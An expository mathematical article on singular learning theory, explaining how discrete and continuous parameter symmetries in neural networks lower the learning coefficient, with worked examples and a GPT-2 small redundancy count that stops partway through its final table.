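# Which kinds of parameter redundancy lower the learning coefficient

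## What the learning coefficient measures

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures the complexity of a model. Classical statistics measures complexity by counting parameters, but for a neural network this count is too high, because some combinations of parameters can change without affecting the output. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which deals with models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions, uses λ instead. In a model without redundancy, λ equals half the number of parameters, and redundancy can only make it smaller.

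### The loss gap and the volume law

Let w stand for all P parameters of a model, and let L(w) be its expected loss, meaning the average over the true data distribution of minus the log probability that the model gives to the data. The loss gap is

K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀),

where w₀ is a parameter that reaches the lowest loss the model can achieve. K is zero at w₀ and at every other optimal parameter, and positive everywhere else. For a network that predicts a vector of numbers under Gaussian noise of variance σ², K has a concrete form: it is the mean squared distance between the network's outputs and the optimal outputs, divided by 2σ².

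Now fix a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where K(w) is at most ε. As ε shrinks, so does the region, and its volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the coefficient by this law. Algebraic geometers call the same number the real log canonical threshold and usually define it through the poles of an integral of a power of K. The two definitions agree because V(ε) determines the integral, and the integral determines the leading behaviour of V(ε).

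When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so the exponent λ is the number of extra bits of precision needed to make an already good parameter twice as good. When λ is small, the low-loss region is large, and a large fraction of it remains each time the tolerance is reduced.

The constant c matters much less than λ. A smooth, invertible change of the model's coordinates stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two positive bounds, so it can change c but not λ. Lau and colleagues prove this invariance, which lets us compute λ in whatever coordinates make K simplest.

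### Regular models have λ = P/2

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, calls a target regular for a model if a single parameter w₀ minimises the loss and the matrix of second derivatives of L at w₀, the Hessian H, is positive definite. Near w₀ the loss gap is then approximately a quadratic bowl,

K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H (w − w₀),

and the region K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid. Each of its P axes has a length proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to (√ε)^P = ε^(P/2). Hence λ = P/2 and m = 1. The curvature of the bowl, which many measures of "flat minima" try to capture, enters only through c, where a factor of 1/√(det H) appears.

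Neural networks are almost never regular. Watanabe notes that in deep learning, the Hessian near a trained parameter generally has rank far smaller than P. When an eigenvalue is zero, the ellipsoid formula divides by zero, so the volume requires a different calculation.

### The free energy

Volume matters to a statistician because of the free energy F, which is minus the log of the probability that a model gives to n data points after averaging over a prior φ(w) on its parameters. Bayesian model comparison prefers the model with the lower F. Watanabe's central theorem gives its growth with n:

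F = n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded,

where L is the average loss of an optimal parameter on the n points.

A short argument connects this to the volume law. Leave sampling noise aside, so that the average loss on the data equals the expected loss. Then F = n·L(w₀) − log Z(n), with

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−n·K(w)) φ(w) dw.

The exponential is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. So Z(n) is roughly the volume of the region K ≤ 1/n, which is c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1) by the law. The negative logarithm of this volume includes the terms λ log n and −(m−1) log log n. If V(ε) = ε^λ, then Z(n) is exactly Γ(λ+1)·n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function.

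At n = 100,000, log n is about 11.5 and log log n about 2.4. Lowering λ by 1/2 therefore lowers the free energy by about 5.8 nats (units of natural logarithm), while raising m from 1 to 2 lowers it by about 2.4. A group of solutions with slightly worse loss can still have the lower free energy if its λ is small enough. At this n, lowering λ by 10 outweighs an increase in loss of up to about 0.00115 per data point. A Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data also depends on λ, exceeding the minimum by about λ/n.

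These results are asymptotic and give no explicit guarantee on the bounded random term at any particular n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) aims to provide non-asymptotic bounds. A network with millions of parameters may be far from the regime where the first two terms are sufficient.

### Four small cases

Four loss gaps in one or two parameters show how λ can differ from P/2. Every parameter ranges from −1 to 1.

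| Loss gap K | V(ε) | P/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√ε | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 4√ε | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε) | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

The first row is the regular case, where w² ≤ ε holds for w between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. In the second row, w₂ has no effect on the loss, so the low-loss region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. The extra parameter changes c from 2 to 4 but not the exponent. In the last row, w⁴ ≤ ε allows |w| up to ε^(1/4), a far wider interval. At ε = 0.0001, the interval has length 0.02 for the quadratic gap and 0.2 for the quartic gap.

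The third row takes a little more work. The condition is |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε, and by symmetry it suffices to measure the corner where both parameters are positive and multiply by four. For w₁ below √ε every w₂ up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. For w₁ above √ε, w₂ may go up to √ε/w₁, and

∫ √ε/w₁ dw₁ from √ε to 1 = √ε·log(1/√ε) = ½√ε·log(1/ε).

Multiplying the sum by four gives the entry in the table. The region is a thin cross along the two axes, and the logarithm comes from the way its arms widen toward the centre. λ is the same as for a single quadratic parameter, but the logarithm raises the multiplicity m to 2.

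Learning coefficients add when K splits into a sum K₁(u) + K₂(v), where u and v are separate groups of parameters. In that case exp(−nK) is a product, so the integral Z(n) factors into Z₁(n)·Z₂(n) and the exponents of n add. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, uses this factorization to prove that λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. He also shows that λ and m stay the same when K is replaced by any function that lies between two positive multiples of it, so the split need only hold up to constant factors. Lin's threshold for a system of equations is 2λ, so halving it gives λ.

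Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and each flat direction adds 0. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, works out a statistical model that contains all three. The model is a mixture of two binomial distributions with two trials each, parameterized by two success probabilities and a mixing weight. The true distribution is a single binomial with success probability 1/2. After a change of coordinates, the loss gap near the optimum behaves like θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴. The mixing weight drops out because the proportions of a mixture don't matter when its components coincide. Adding the contributions gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4, and Kurumadani gets the same value by the full algebraic route. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2, half the parameter count.

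A direction is flat in this sense if moving along it from any nearby starting point leaves K unchanged. In the cross-shaped case, K = (w₁w₂)² is zero along both axes, but neither axis is a flat direction, because moving along one leaves K unchanged only while the other parameter is exactly zero. K therefore does not split into separate pieces at the origin, and the addition rule does not apply. Counting the axes as two flat directions would wrongly give a coefficient of 0.

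For gaps that do not split, the general method is to change coordinates until K becomes a product of powers. By a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, such coordinates exist for any analytic K. In each patch, with coordinates u, K becomes u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)⋯, and the volume element is multiplied by |u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)⋯|. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. The cross is already a product with k₁ = k₂ = 1 and no volume factor, so both coordinates give 1/2 and m = 2. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with a volume factor |u|. So λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the sum of 1/2 from each of the two quadratic directions.

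### The local coefficient and the global one

So far V(ε) has covered the whole parameter space. Someone with a trained network usually cares about the neighbourhood of one parameter, and the optimal set can look very different from place to place. The local learning coefficient at an optimal parameter is the exponent in the same volume law when V(ε) includes only the volume inside a small ball around that parameter.

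The function K = w₁²·w₂⁴ is minimized on both axes. Near a point on the line w₁ = 0 other than the origin, w₂ is roughly constant and K behaves like a multiple of w₁², so the local coefficient is 1/2. Near such a point on the line w₂ = 0, K behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴, so the local coefficient is 1/4. It is also 1/4 at the origin. Over the square [−1, 1]², the region where K < ε has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε, so the global coefficient is 1/4.

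In general, the global λ is the smallest local value over the optimal set, because ε^(1/4) is much larger than ε^(1/2) when ε is small, so the most degenerate part of the set holds nearly all of the volume. Finding that part can be hard. Lin conjectures that the minimum always occurs where the function's Taylor series starts at the highest degree, as it does at the origin in this example. The difference between local and global values also matters for published comparisons. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) measure local values at randomly chosen optimal parameters and compare them with a theoretical global value. They expect the two to be close but say they are not certain.

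The local coefficient also depends on the size of the ball. Around the point (0, 0.3) in the example, a ball of radius 0.1 gives 1/2, while a ball of radius 0.5 reaches the line w₂ = 0 and gives 1/4. To handle this, Lau and colleagues assume that the chosen parameter is at least as degenerate as any other minimiser in the ball. They need this assumption to use the local coefficient in a local version of the free-energy formula.

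Both coefficients depend on the model and the target together, not just on the function the model has learned. Lau and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model, f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), in which f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the target is f₁, the optimum is w = 1, K is quadratic there and λ = 1/2. If the target is the lookup table, the optimum is w = 0, K grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The more complicated function is therefore easier to represent in this model. They admit the example is contrived, but it shows that λ does not measure the intrinsic complexity of a task.

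### Conditions

The volume law needs K to be real analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Hironaka's theorem depends on this, and smoothness is not enough. For example, K = exp(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at zero, and its V(ε) is 2/√(log 1/ε), which does not scale as any positive power of ε. ReLU networks are not analytic at some parameters, a complication better discussed with the effects of the data.

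Parameter space must be compact and the prior positive on the optimal set. Without compactness, the strip in the second small case would have infinite area. Without positivity, the prior can change the exponent. For example, if K = w² and the prior density is proportional to |w|, the prior mass of the low-loss region is proportional to ε, so λ is 1 instead of 1/2. The optimal parameter should also lie in the interior, because the shape of a boundary can change the answer. Lin finds that the threshold of xy² near the corner of a wedge is 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x and 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y. The optimal set cannot always be kept away from the boundary. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) analyses polynomial networks whose rescaling symmetries extend the optimal set to infinity, so any compact domain has to cut through it. This is harmless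 unless the most degenerate optimal parameters lie only on the cut.

The free-energy formula also requires the random fluctuations of the loss to satisfy a technical bound called relatively finite variance, which holds only if all optimal parameters give the same predictions. The bound holds automatically when the model can realise the target exactly, or when the target is regular. As Watanabe warned in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), it does not hold in general when the target is unrealisable and the model is singular. Networks trained on natural data may well fall into this case, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for them. The volume law does not need this assumption, because it concerns K alone and involves no sampling.

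### The running example

A small network makes the accounting concrete. It has 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units with biases, and 5 outputs without biases:

f(x, w) = B·max(0, A·x + b),

where the maximum acts on each hidden unit separately. The matrix A holds 200 weights, b holds 20 biases and B holds 100 weights, so P = 320 and P/2 = 160. The target is a network of the same shape with parameter w₀, and unit Gaussian noise blurs its outputs, so the model can realise the target by construction and K(w) is half the mean squared difference between f(x, w) and f(x, w₀). The inputs follow a standard normal distribution unless stated otherwise, and the parameters live in a large box with a positive prior. Furman and Lau tested their sampling estimates of λ on a network of similar size, with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and ten outputs.

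If the example were regular, halving the tolerance would divide the low-loss volume by 2^160, but the true factor is smaller. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, state that λ is at most half the codimension of the optimal set, or (P − d)/2, where d is the dimension of that set. So λ is at most 160 here, and each dimension of the optimal set lowers the bound by 1/2. Higher-order flatness can push λ below the bound. For the loss w⁴ in one dimension, the optimal set is a single point, so the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4.

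To find how far below 160 the coefficient lies at a given w₀, we first check whether the discrete symmetries, such as exchanges of hidden units, change the exponent or only the constant c. We then count the continuous symmetries that the architecture has for every input, and check whether w₀ is a singular point, where the network loses more freedom than those symmetries explain. Next we check whether the data leave some parameters with no influence on the loss. We measure the coefficient last because a sampled estimate gives only a total, which we can judge only against the reductions already counted.

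## Discrete symmetries: permutations and sign flips

### Counting the copies

In the running example, hidden unit i adds B_i·max(0, A_i·x + b_i) to the output, where A_i is its row of A and B_i its column of B. Swapping all the weights and biases of two units only reorders the sum, so a layer of H units has H! arrangements that compute the same function, or about 2.4 × 10^18 for H = 20. These permutations are a discrete symmetry, meaning a finite set of parameter changes that leave the function the same for every input.

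Odd activation functions such as tanh, for which s(−z) = −s(z), add sign flips. Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged, because the sign changes cancel. Each unit can flip independently, so together with permutations a layer of H units has 2^H·H! equivalent copies, and the counts for different layers multiply. In *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) count 1.31 × 10^254 copies for one layer of 128 tanh units and about 2.58 × 10^54 for three layers of 16. According to *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of online notes, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen had largely worked out this symmetry group by 1993.

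ReLU is not odd, so the running example has no general sign-flip symmetry. Because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), flipping the signs of the incoming weights and biases of a set of units preserves the function only if their linear parts, B_i(A_i·x + b_i), add up to zero. A typical w₀ has no such set. The remaining symmetries are the 20! permutations and the continuous symmetries covered in the next section.

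### Why the copies change only the constant

Let T be a permutation or a sign flip. It leaves K unchanged, and since it only reorders coordinates or reverses their signs, it also preserves volume. So T carries the low-loss region around w₀ onto a region of equal volume around T(w₀). If w₀ has N separate copies and no other parameter is optimal, then

V(ε) = N·V₁(ε) ≈ N·c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where V₁ is the volume around one copy. The factor N multiplies c and leaves λ and m alone. In the free energy it appears as −log N, which does not depend on n. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, give the same reason in a study of attention on graphs: a finite group takes a parameter to finitely many others, so it creates no flat directions.

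The prior can change N but not the conclusion. Wiese and colleagues show that if the prior is symmetric, as an isotropic Gaussian is, the integral over all parameters equals N times the integral over one copy. If the prior is asymmetric, the copies have unequal weights, and N becomes a weighted count that still does not depend on n.

The volume law for the local coefficient has the same λ but lacks even the factor N, because a small ball around a parameter with distinct units contains only one copy. Let u_i be the vector of all of unit i's weights and its bias. Exchanging units i and j moves the parameter by √2·|u_i − u_j|, so a ball with a smaller radius excludes the exchanged copy. In a ReLU network, rescaling the exchanged units can bring the copy closer, but the distance stays positive unless one unit is a rescaled version of the other.

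### When the constant matters

For the running example, log 20! is about 42. The next section derives λ = 150 for a typical w₀, which makes λ log n about 2,070 at n = 1,000,000. The permutations thus lower the free energy by about 2% of the leading complexity term, λ log n.

Two per cent of a large number can still exceed the differences that decide a model comparison. Lowering λ by 1/2 at this n saves only 6.9 nats, so the permutations have the same effect as lowering λ by about 3. At n = 1,000 the equivalent reduction is about 6. In general it is log N / log n, which goes to zero slowly as n grows.

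The same arithmetic works for large networks. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) gives a count of order 10^6000 symmetries for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The natural logarithm of that number is about 13,800, which at n = 1,000,000 is equivalent to lowering λ by 1,000. For comparison, half the parameter count is more than five million, though the λ of a trained network may be far below that.

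Other constants are just as large. With λ = 150, the loss gap near w₀ has 300 quadratic directions, whose curvatures contribute ½ log det H to the free energy, with H restricted to those directions. Raising every curvature by a third adds about 43 nats, which cancels the permutation term. Including log N in a free-energy estimate is therefore useful only if the estimate also includes the curvature and the prior density. Calculations that expand the loss around a single trained parameter usually include both but omit log N. This omission biases comparisons between architectures with different numbers of copies. For example, changing 20 ReLU units to tanh adds 20 log 2, or about 14 nats, to log N because of sign flips.

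Prediction does not require sampling the symmetric copies of a solution. Wiese and colleagues sampled the posterior of the network with three layers of 16 tanh units using independent Markov chains, taking one sample from each. The range of sampled functions had stopped growing by 1,274 chains, although the posterior has about 10^54 copies of every solution. They chose 1,274 by assuming three functionally different solutions, so it is not a general rule.

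The log N term is also correct only if the copies are separate at tolerance 1/n. For a network of 128 tanh units with one input, one output and no biases, λ is 128 if the target uses 128 distinct units. At n = 1,000, λ log n is then about 884 and log N is about 585. But the 128 curves are too similar to distinguish using a thousand noisy data points, so the low-loss regions of different copies overlap and the factor N overcounts them.

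### Copies that merge

Overlap becomes exact when the symmetry leaves the optimal parameter where it is. Take a linear unit whose incoming and outgoing weights share a single value w, so that its output is w²x. Let the target be ax, with unit noise and inputs whose mean square is 2. The loss gap is

K(w) = (w² − a)²,

and the sign flip from w to −w leaves it unchanged. For a above 0 there are two wells, at √a and −√a. Near each of them K is approximately 4a times the squared distance from the minimum, so λ = 1/2. At a = 0 the two wells merge at w = 0, the fixed point of the flip. There K = w⁴ and λ = 1/4.

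The volume is 2√(a + √ε) − 2√(a − √ε) when √ε is below a, and 2√(a + √ε) otherwise, provided w ranges far enough. For three values of a it comes to:

| Tolerance ε | a = 0.25 | a = 0.01 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.040 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0040 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00040 | 0.0020 | 0.020 |

Each step down the table divides the tolerance by 100, which divides the volume by 10 when λ = 1/2 and by about 3.2 when λ = 1/4. The wells for a = 0.01 separate only below ε = a² = 10⁻⁴. The relevant tolerance for n data points is 1/n, so with far fewer than 10,000 data points the free energy is close to that of the merged case, even though the exact λ is 1/2.

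A fixed point of a symmetry is flat along any direction the symmetry reverses. If a symmetry T fixes w₀ and reverses a direction v, the network computes the same function at w₀ + tv and w₀ − tv, so the first derivative of its output along v is zero. With a smooth activation, K grows no faster than t⁴ along v. With ReLU, the kink usually makes K grow like |t|³, which is still flatter than a quadratic.

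If two units of the running example have identical weights and biases, exchanging them leaves the parameter unchanged and reverses 16 directions in parameter space, one for each parameter of a unit. Moving along any of these directions does not change the network's output to first order. The number of distinct permuted copies of the parameter also falls from 20! to 20!/2. How far λ drops depends on the higher-order terms, which a later section covers.

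The number of optimal parameters that merge does not determine how much λ drops. Consider a model with two parameters, written in polar coordinates as r and θ, and the three outputs r², r^N·cos Nθ and r^N·sin Nθ. Rotating the parameters by one N-th of a turn leaves the outputs unchanged. A target away from the origin has N optimal parameters, each with λ = 1. When the target is at the origin, K is proportional to r⁴ + r^(2N), so the low-loss region is roughly a disc with area proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2 for every N ≥ 2.

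Fixed points of this kind require a unit that is inactive or duplicates another up to scale, at least in polynomial networks, whose activation raises its input to a fixed power r. In *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, Graziani (2026) calls a parameter full when every weight matrix has maximal rank, every hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. No permutation or rescaling except the identity fixes a full parameter. These transformations replace each row of the first weight matrix with a multiple of some row. Because no row is zero and no two are proportional, the matrix stays the same only if every row is left alone, and the same argument then applies to each later layer. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether training brings parameters near ones with duplicated or inactive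 units.

λ can also fall at points that a symmetry does not fix. In the note on learning coefficients, Graziani analyses a network with one input and one hidden unit, whose output is b·a^r·x^r. With both weights between −1 and 1, λ is 1/2 for any nonzero target that the interior can realise and 1/(2r) for the zero target. For r = 2, these values are 1/2 and 1/4, the same as for the merging wells, and λ is lowest at points with a = 0, which the sign flip of a fixes. For r = 3, λ drops to 1/6, again at points with a = 0, but the sign flip now also reverses b and so moves all of these points except the origin. In both cases, the flatness of K determines λ.

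### Branches that meet without a symmetry

Different parameters can also give the same function even when no symmetry of the network connects them. Suppose a model has one parameter t and two outputs, t² − 1 and t³ − t. As t varies, the outputs trace a curve that crosses itself at the origin, at t = 1 and t = −1, forming what geometers call a node. When the target is this node, K has a quadratic minimum at each of these two values of t, so λ = 1/2, the same as for every other target on the curve. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) distinguishes nodes from cusps, where the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, loses rank.

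Graziani's earlier paper has an example in a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and two outputs. The activation is squaring and there are no biases. The target outputs are (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². One solution computes x and y in the first layer, and x² + y² and x² − y² in the second. Another starts from x + y and x − y, builds x² + y² and 2xy, and obtains the second output as (x² + y²)² − (2xy)². Permutations and rescalings cannot turn x and y into x + y and x − y, so the two solutions lie on separate orbits, an orbit being all the parameters that the symmetries reach from one of them. (A third orbit needs complex weights.)

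The network has 12 weights and four rescalings, which leaves eight effective dimensions. The Jacobian has rank 8 at each solution, but the tangent directions of the two solutions together span at least nine dimensions. The set of functions that the network can compute is therefore singular at this target. The learning coefficient is still 4, half the number of effective dimensions, with m = 1, as at a typical target.

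The global λ is the minimum of the local values, and each local value depends only on the branch of functions near one parameter. At a parameter with full rank, suitable coordinates make K comparable to a sum of d squares, where d is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. A second branch adds another volume proportional to ε^(d/2), which changes only the constant factor in the total volume.

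Graziani's theorem, λ = d/2 and m = 1, holds under these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, has power activations and no biases, and its architecture admits full parameters.
- Gaussian noise perturbs the coefficients of the output polynomial.
- The parameter domain is compact, is the closure of its interior and is cut out by polynomial inequalities; the prior is smooth and positive on it.
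- Some parameter in the interior computes the target, and the target is neither a function that non-full parameters compute nor a limit of such functions.
- The Jacobian has rank d at every real parameter in the domain that computes the target.

Placing the noise on the coefficients instead of the outputs does not change λ if the inputs have a probability density and finite moments. This follows from Lin's comparison result, because the mean squared output distance then lies between two positive multiples of the squared coefficient distance.

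The rank condition is the hardest to check because it concerns every solution, including those that nobody has found. If it fails at an interior parameter, λ drops below d/2, as a later section explains. Graziani proves that the condition holds for networks with one hidden layer whose widths do not increase from input to output, if the activation power is at least 3, or if it is 2 and the hidden and output widths are equal. It also holds when all activation powers are equal and exceed 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where D is the largest hidden width and L is the number of weight matrices. For a single hidden layer of 20 units, this bound is 3,420.

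For 18 larger architectures with the same kind of crossing, no one has determined the full set of real solutions, so we know only that λ ≤ d/2. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks. The volume argument still applies to the running example. If an unrelated set of weights also computed the target function, its low-loss volume would add to that around w₀, and the global λ would be the smaller of the two exponents.

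## Continuous symmetries built into the architecture

A continuous symmetry takes a parameter to infinitely many equivalent ones, whereas permutations and sign flips give only finitely many and so change only the constant c. The standard example is rescaling a ReLU unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the network's function unchanged, because max(0, s·z) = s·max(0, z). As s varies, the parameter traces a curve on which the loss gap K is constant. With several such symmetries, the curve becomes a surface. This curve or surface is called the orbit, and g denotes its dimension. In the regular case, where K rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the orbit, each orbit dimension lowers λ by 1/2.

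### Two weights with a fixed product

The smallest case has two parameters and the loss gap K = (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever b = 1/a. For a given positive a, the condition K ≤ ε holds for b in an interval of length 2√ε/a. Let both parameters range from −R to R. Then a runs from about 1/R to R along the positive branch of the optimal curve, and the area is

∫ 2√ε/a da from 1/R to R = 4√ε·log R.

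The negative branch adds the same volume, for a total of 8√ε·log R. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1, although the model has two parameters. The volume has no logarithm in ε because the two branches of this curve never meet, unlike the two lines where (w₁w₂)² = 0.

A quicker derivation uses the coordinates a and u = ab near any point of the curve. Then K = (u − 1)², which doesn't depend on a, so u contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient and a contributes 0.

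### The general rule

The same change of coordinates works for any network whose Jacobian J, taken over all inputs in the data, has rank P − g at w₀. This is the highest rank possible there, because moving along the orbit leaves every output unchanged, so J maps the g directions tangent to the orbit to zero. The rank is also P − g throughout a neighbourhood of w₀, because a small enough change in the parameters cannot lower it, and nearby orbits have dimension at least g, so it cannot rise.

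The constant-rank theorem of calculus then supplies local coordinates (x, t), with P − g components in x and g components in t, such that the outputs depend only on x. A smooth, invertible change of the output coordinates turns the outputs into x itself, padded with zeros. For squared error, or any loss with positive curvature in the outputs, it follows that

C₁·|x|² ≤ K ≤ C₂·|x|²

for two positive constants. Up to constant factors, K therefore has P − g quadratic directions and g flat ones, which gives

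λ = (P − g)/2 and m = 1.

Graziani uses this argument for polynomial networks, and Varadarajan and colleagues use it for an attention head. It needs no resolution of singularities, and K need not be analytic, which helps with ReLU. It also gives a practical test, which is to compare the rank of J at w₀ with P − g. If they are equal, the local coefficient is exactly (P − g)/2. If the rank is lower, (P − g)/2 is only an upper bound, because the optimal set contains the orbit.

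### The running example

Each of the 20 hidden units has one rescaling, so g = 20 and the rule predicts λ = (320 − 20)/2 = 150. We still have to check that J has rank 300, meaning that rescalings are the only parameter changes with no first-order effect on the output.

Append a 1 to the input x to get x̃, so that unit i receives u_i·x̃, where u_i contains its incoming weights and bias. If the parameters change by small amounts δu_i and δB_i, the output changes to first order by

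Σ_i [δB_i·max(0, u_i·x̃) + B_i·(δu_i·x̃)·1(u_i·x̃ > 0)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose this sum is zero for every input. Unit i switches on at the hyperplane u_i·x̃ = 0. When x crosses it, the second term for unit i jumps by B_i·(δu_i·x̃), and no other unit has a jump there to cancel it. So δu_i·x̃ must vanish on the whole hyperplane, which forces δu_i = c_i·u_i for some number c_i. What remains of unit i is (δB_i + c_i·B_i)·max(0, u_i·x̃). This has a crease at the hyperplane unless δB_i = −c_i·B_i. These two conditions describe an infinitesimal rescaling of unit i, with one free number per unit.

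The rank is 300 and the local coefficient is 150 if every unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, no two units share a hyperplane, and the inputs reach every hyperplane, as normally distributed inputs do. For a typical w₀, 150 is also the global coefficient, because the target function has 20 separate creases and any network of the same shape that computes it must use one unit for each. The possible solutions are then permuted and rescaled copies of w₀.

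Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, derives the same number algebraically. She divides the input space into regions where a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is linear, then sums coefficients over groups of hidden units. A unit alone in its group has five outgoing weights, ten incoming weights and a bias, and the rescaling symmetry removes one from that count, so the unit contributes (5 + 11 − 1)/2 = 7.5. Twenty such units give 150, with m = 1.

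Aoyagi also treats a softmax output, the function that turns a vector of scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. If the five outputs of the running example fed a softmax, each unit would contribute (4 + 11 − 1)/2 = 7, and λ would be 140. Counting symmetries gives the same λ, because adding one 20-component vector to all five rows of B leaves the probabilities unchanged, which raises g from 20 to 40.

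### A catalogue of symmetries

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of common components. The table lists the continuous ones and the dimension each adds when the weights involved are in general position.

| Component | Change that preserves the function | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer with h units | multiply a unit's incoming weights by s > 0, divide its outgoing weights by s | h |
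| Layer of h units with activation z^r | multiply incoming weights by s, divide outgoing weights by s^r | h |
| Radial activation, which rescales a vector of length h by a function of its norm | rotate the hidden vector and undo the rotation in the next layer | h(h − 1)/2 |
| Two linear maps with inner width k | insert an invertible k × k matrix and its inverse | k² |
| One attention head of width k, queries and keys | the same | k² |
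| One attention head of width k, values and outputs | the same | k² |
| Batch normalisation of h linear features | rescale the incoming weights of each feature | h |
| Softmax of a linear map with n inputs | add one vector to the weights of every class | n |

Activation functions such as tanh and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in many language models, have no rescaling symmetry, so layers that use them add nothing to g. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) confirm that the count is complete for the activation z^r when r is large. The set of functions such a network can compute then has dimension P minus the number of hidden units.

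The k² entries are the largest in the table because an invertible matrix mixes all k inner channels. Take a product C = A·Bᵀ, where A and B are d × k matrices with k ≤ d. Replacing A by A·S and B by B·S⁻ᵀ leaves C unchanged for any invertible S. If A and B both have rank k, some k rows of A form an invertible block A₁, and we can write

C = (A·A₁⁻¹)·(A₁·Bᵀ).

The first factor contains a k × k identity block and (d − k)k free entries. The second has kd free entries. These 2dk − k² numbers determine C and are determined by it, while the k² entries of A₁ are flat directions. If the loss responds quadratically to every change in C, then

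λ = (2dk − k²)/2 and m = 1.

Varadarajan and colleagues prove this formula for the query–key pair of a graph attention model that learns from a teacher of rank k. Targets of lower rank need a different calculation. They also stress that the condition on the loss depends on the vectors the head reads, so one must check it rather than assume it from the architecture.

The symmetry makes k² of the 2dk weights redundant, a fraction of k/(2d). When k = d, half the weights are redundant, because a product of two square matrices can express no more than a single one. In a typical attention head, k is much smaller than d, so the fraction is small.

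### The budget for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 124,439,808 parameters. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads of width 64, which read from and write to the residual stream, a shared vector of length 768. Each head has a query–key pair and a value–output pair of weight matrices, and each pair contributes 64² redundant dimensions. The total is 144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648, or 0.95% of the parameters. Redundant dimensions make up 64/(2 × 768), or about 4%, of each pair's weights, but their share of the whole model is smaller because most of GPT-2's parameters are in its token embeddings and feed-forward layers.

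The feed-forward layers use GELU, so their 36,864 hidden units have no rescaling symmetry. Replacing GELU with ReLU would add one redundant dimension per unit, or 0.03% of the parameters. A ReLU unit with 768 incoming weights, 768 outgoing weights and a bias has only one redundant parameter out of 1,537. In the running example, each unit has 16 parameters, so rescaling makes 6% of them redundant. Rescaling matters less in wider layers because each unit has more parameters but still only one rescaling.

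The biases and the normalisation layers make smaller contributions. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation, and GPT-2 then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. As *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes, the normalised vectors lie on a sphere inside the plane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. Each row of a matrix applied to such a vector can therefore change along one direction without effect. A layer can also add any multiple of the all-ones vector to the residual stream, because the next normalisation removes it.

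Summing over the whole model gives the following.

| Source of redundancy in GPT-2 small | Count | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Query–key pairs | 144 × 64² | 589,824 |
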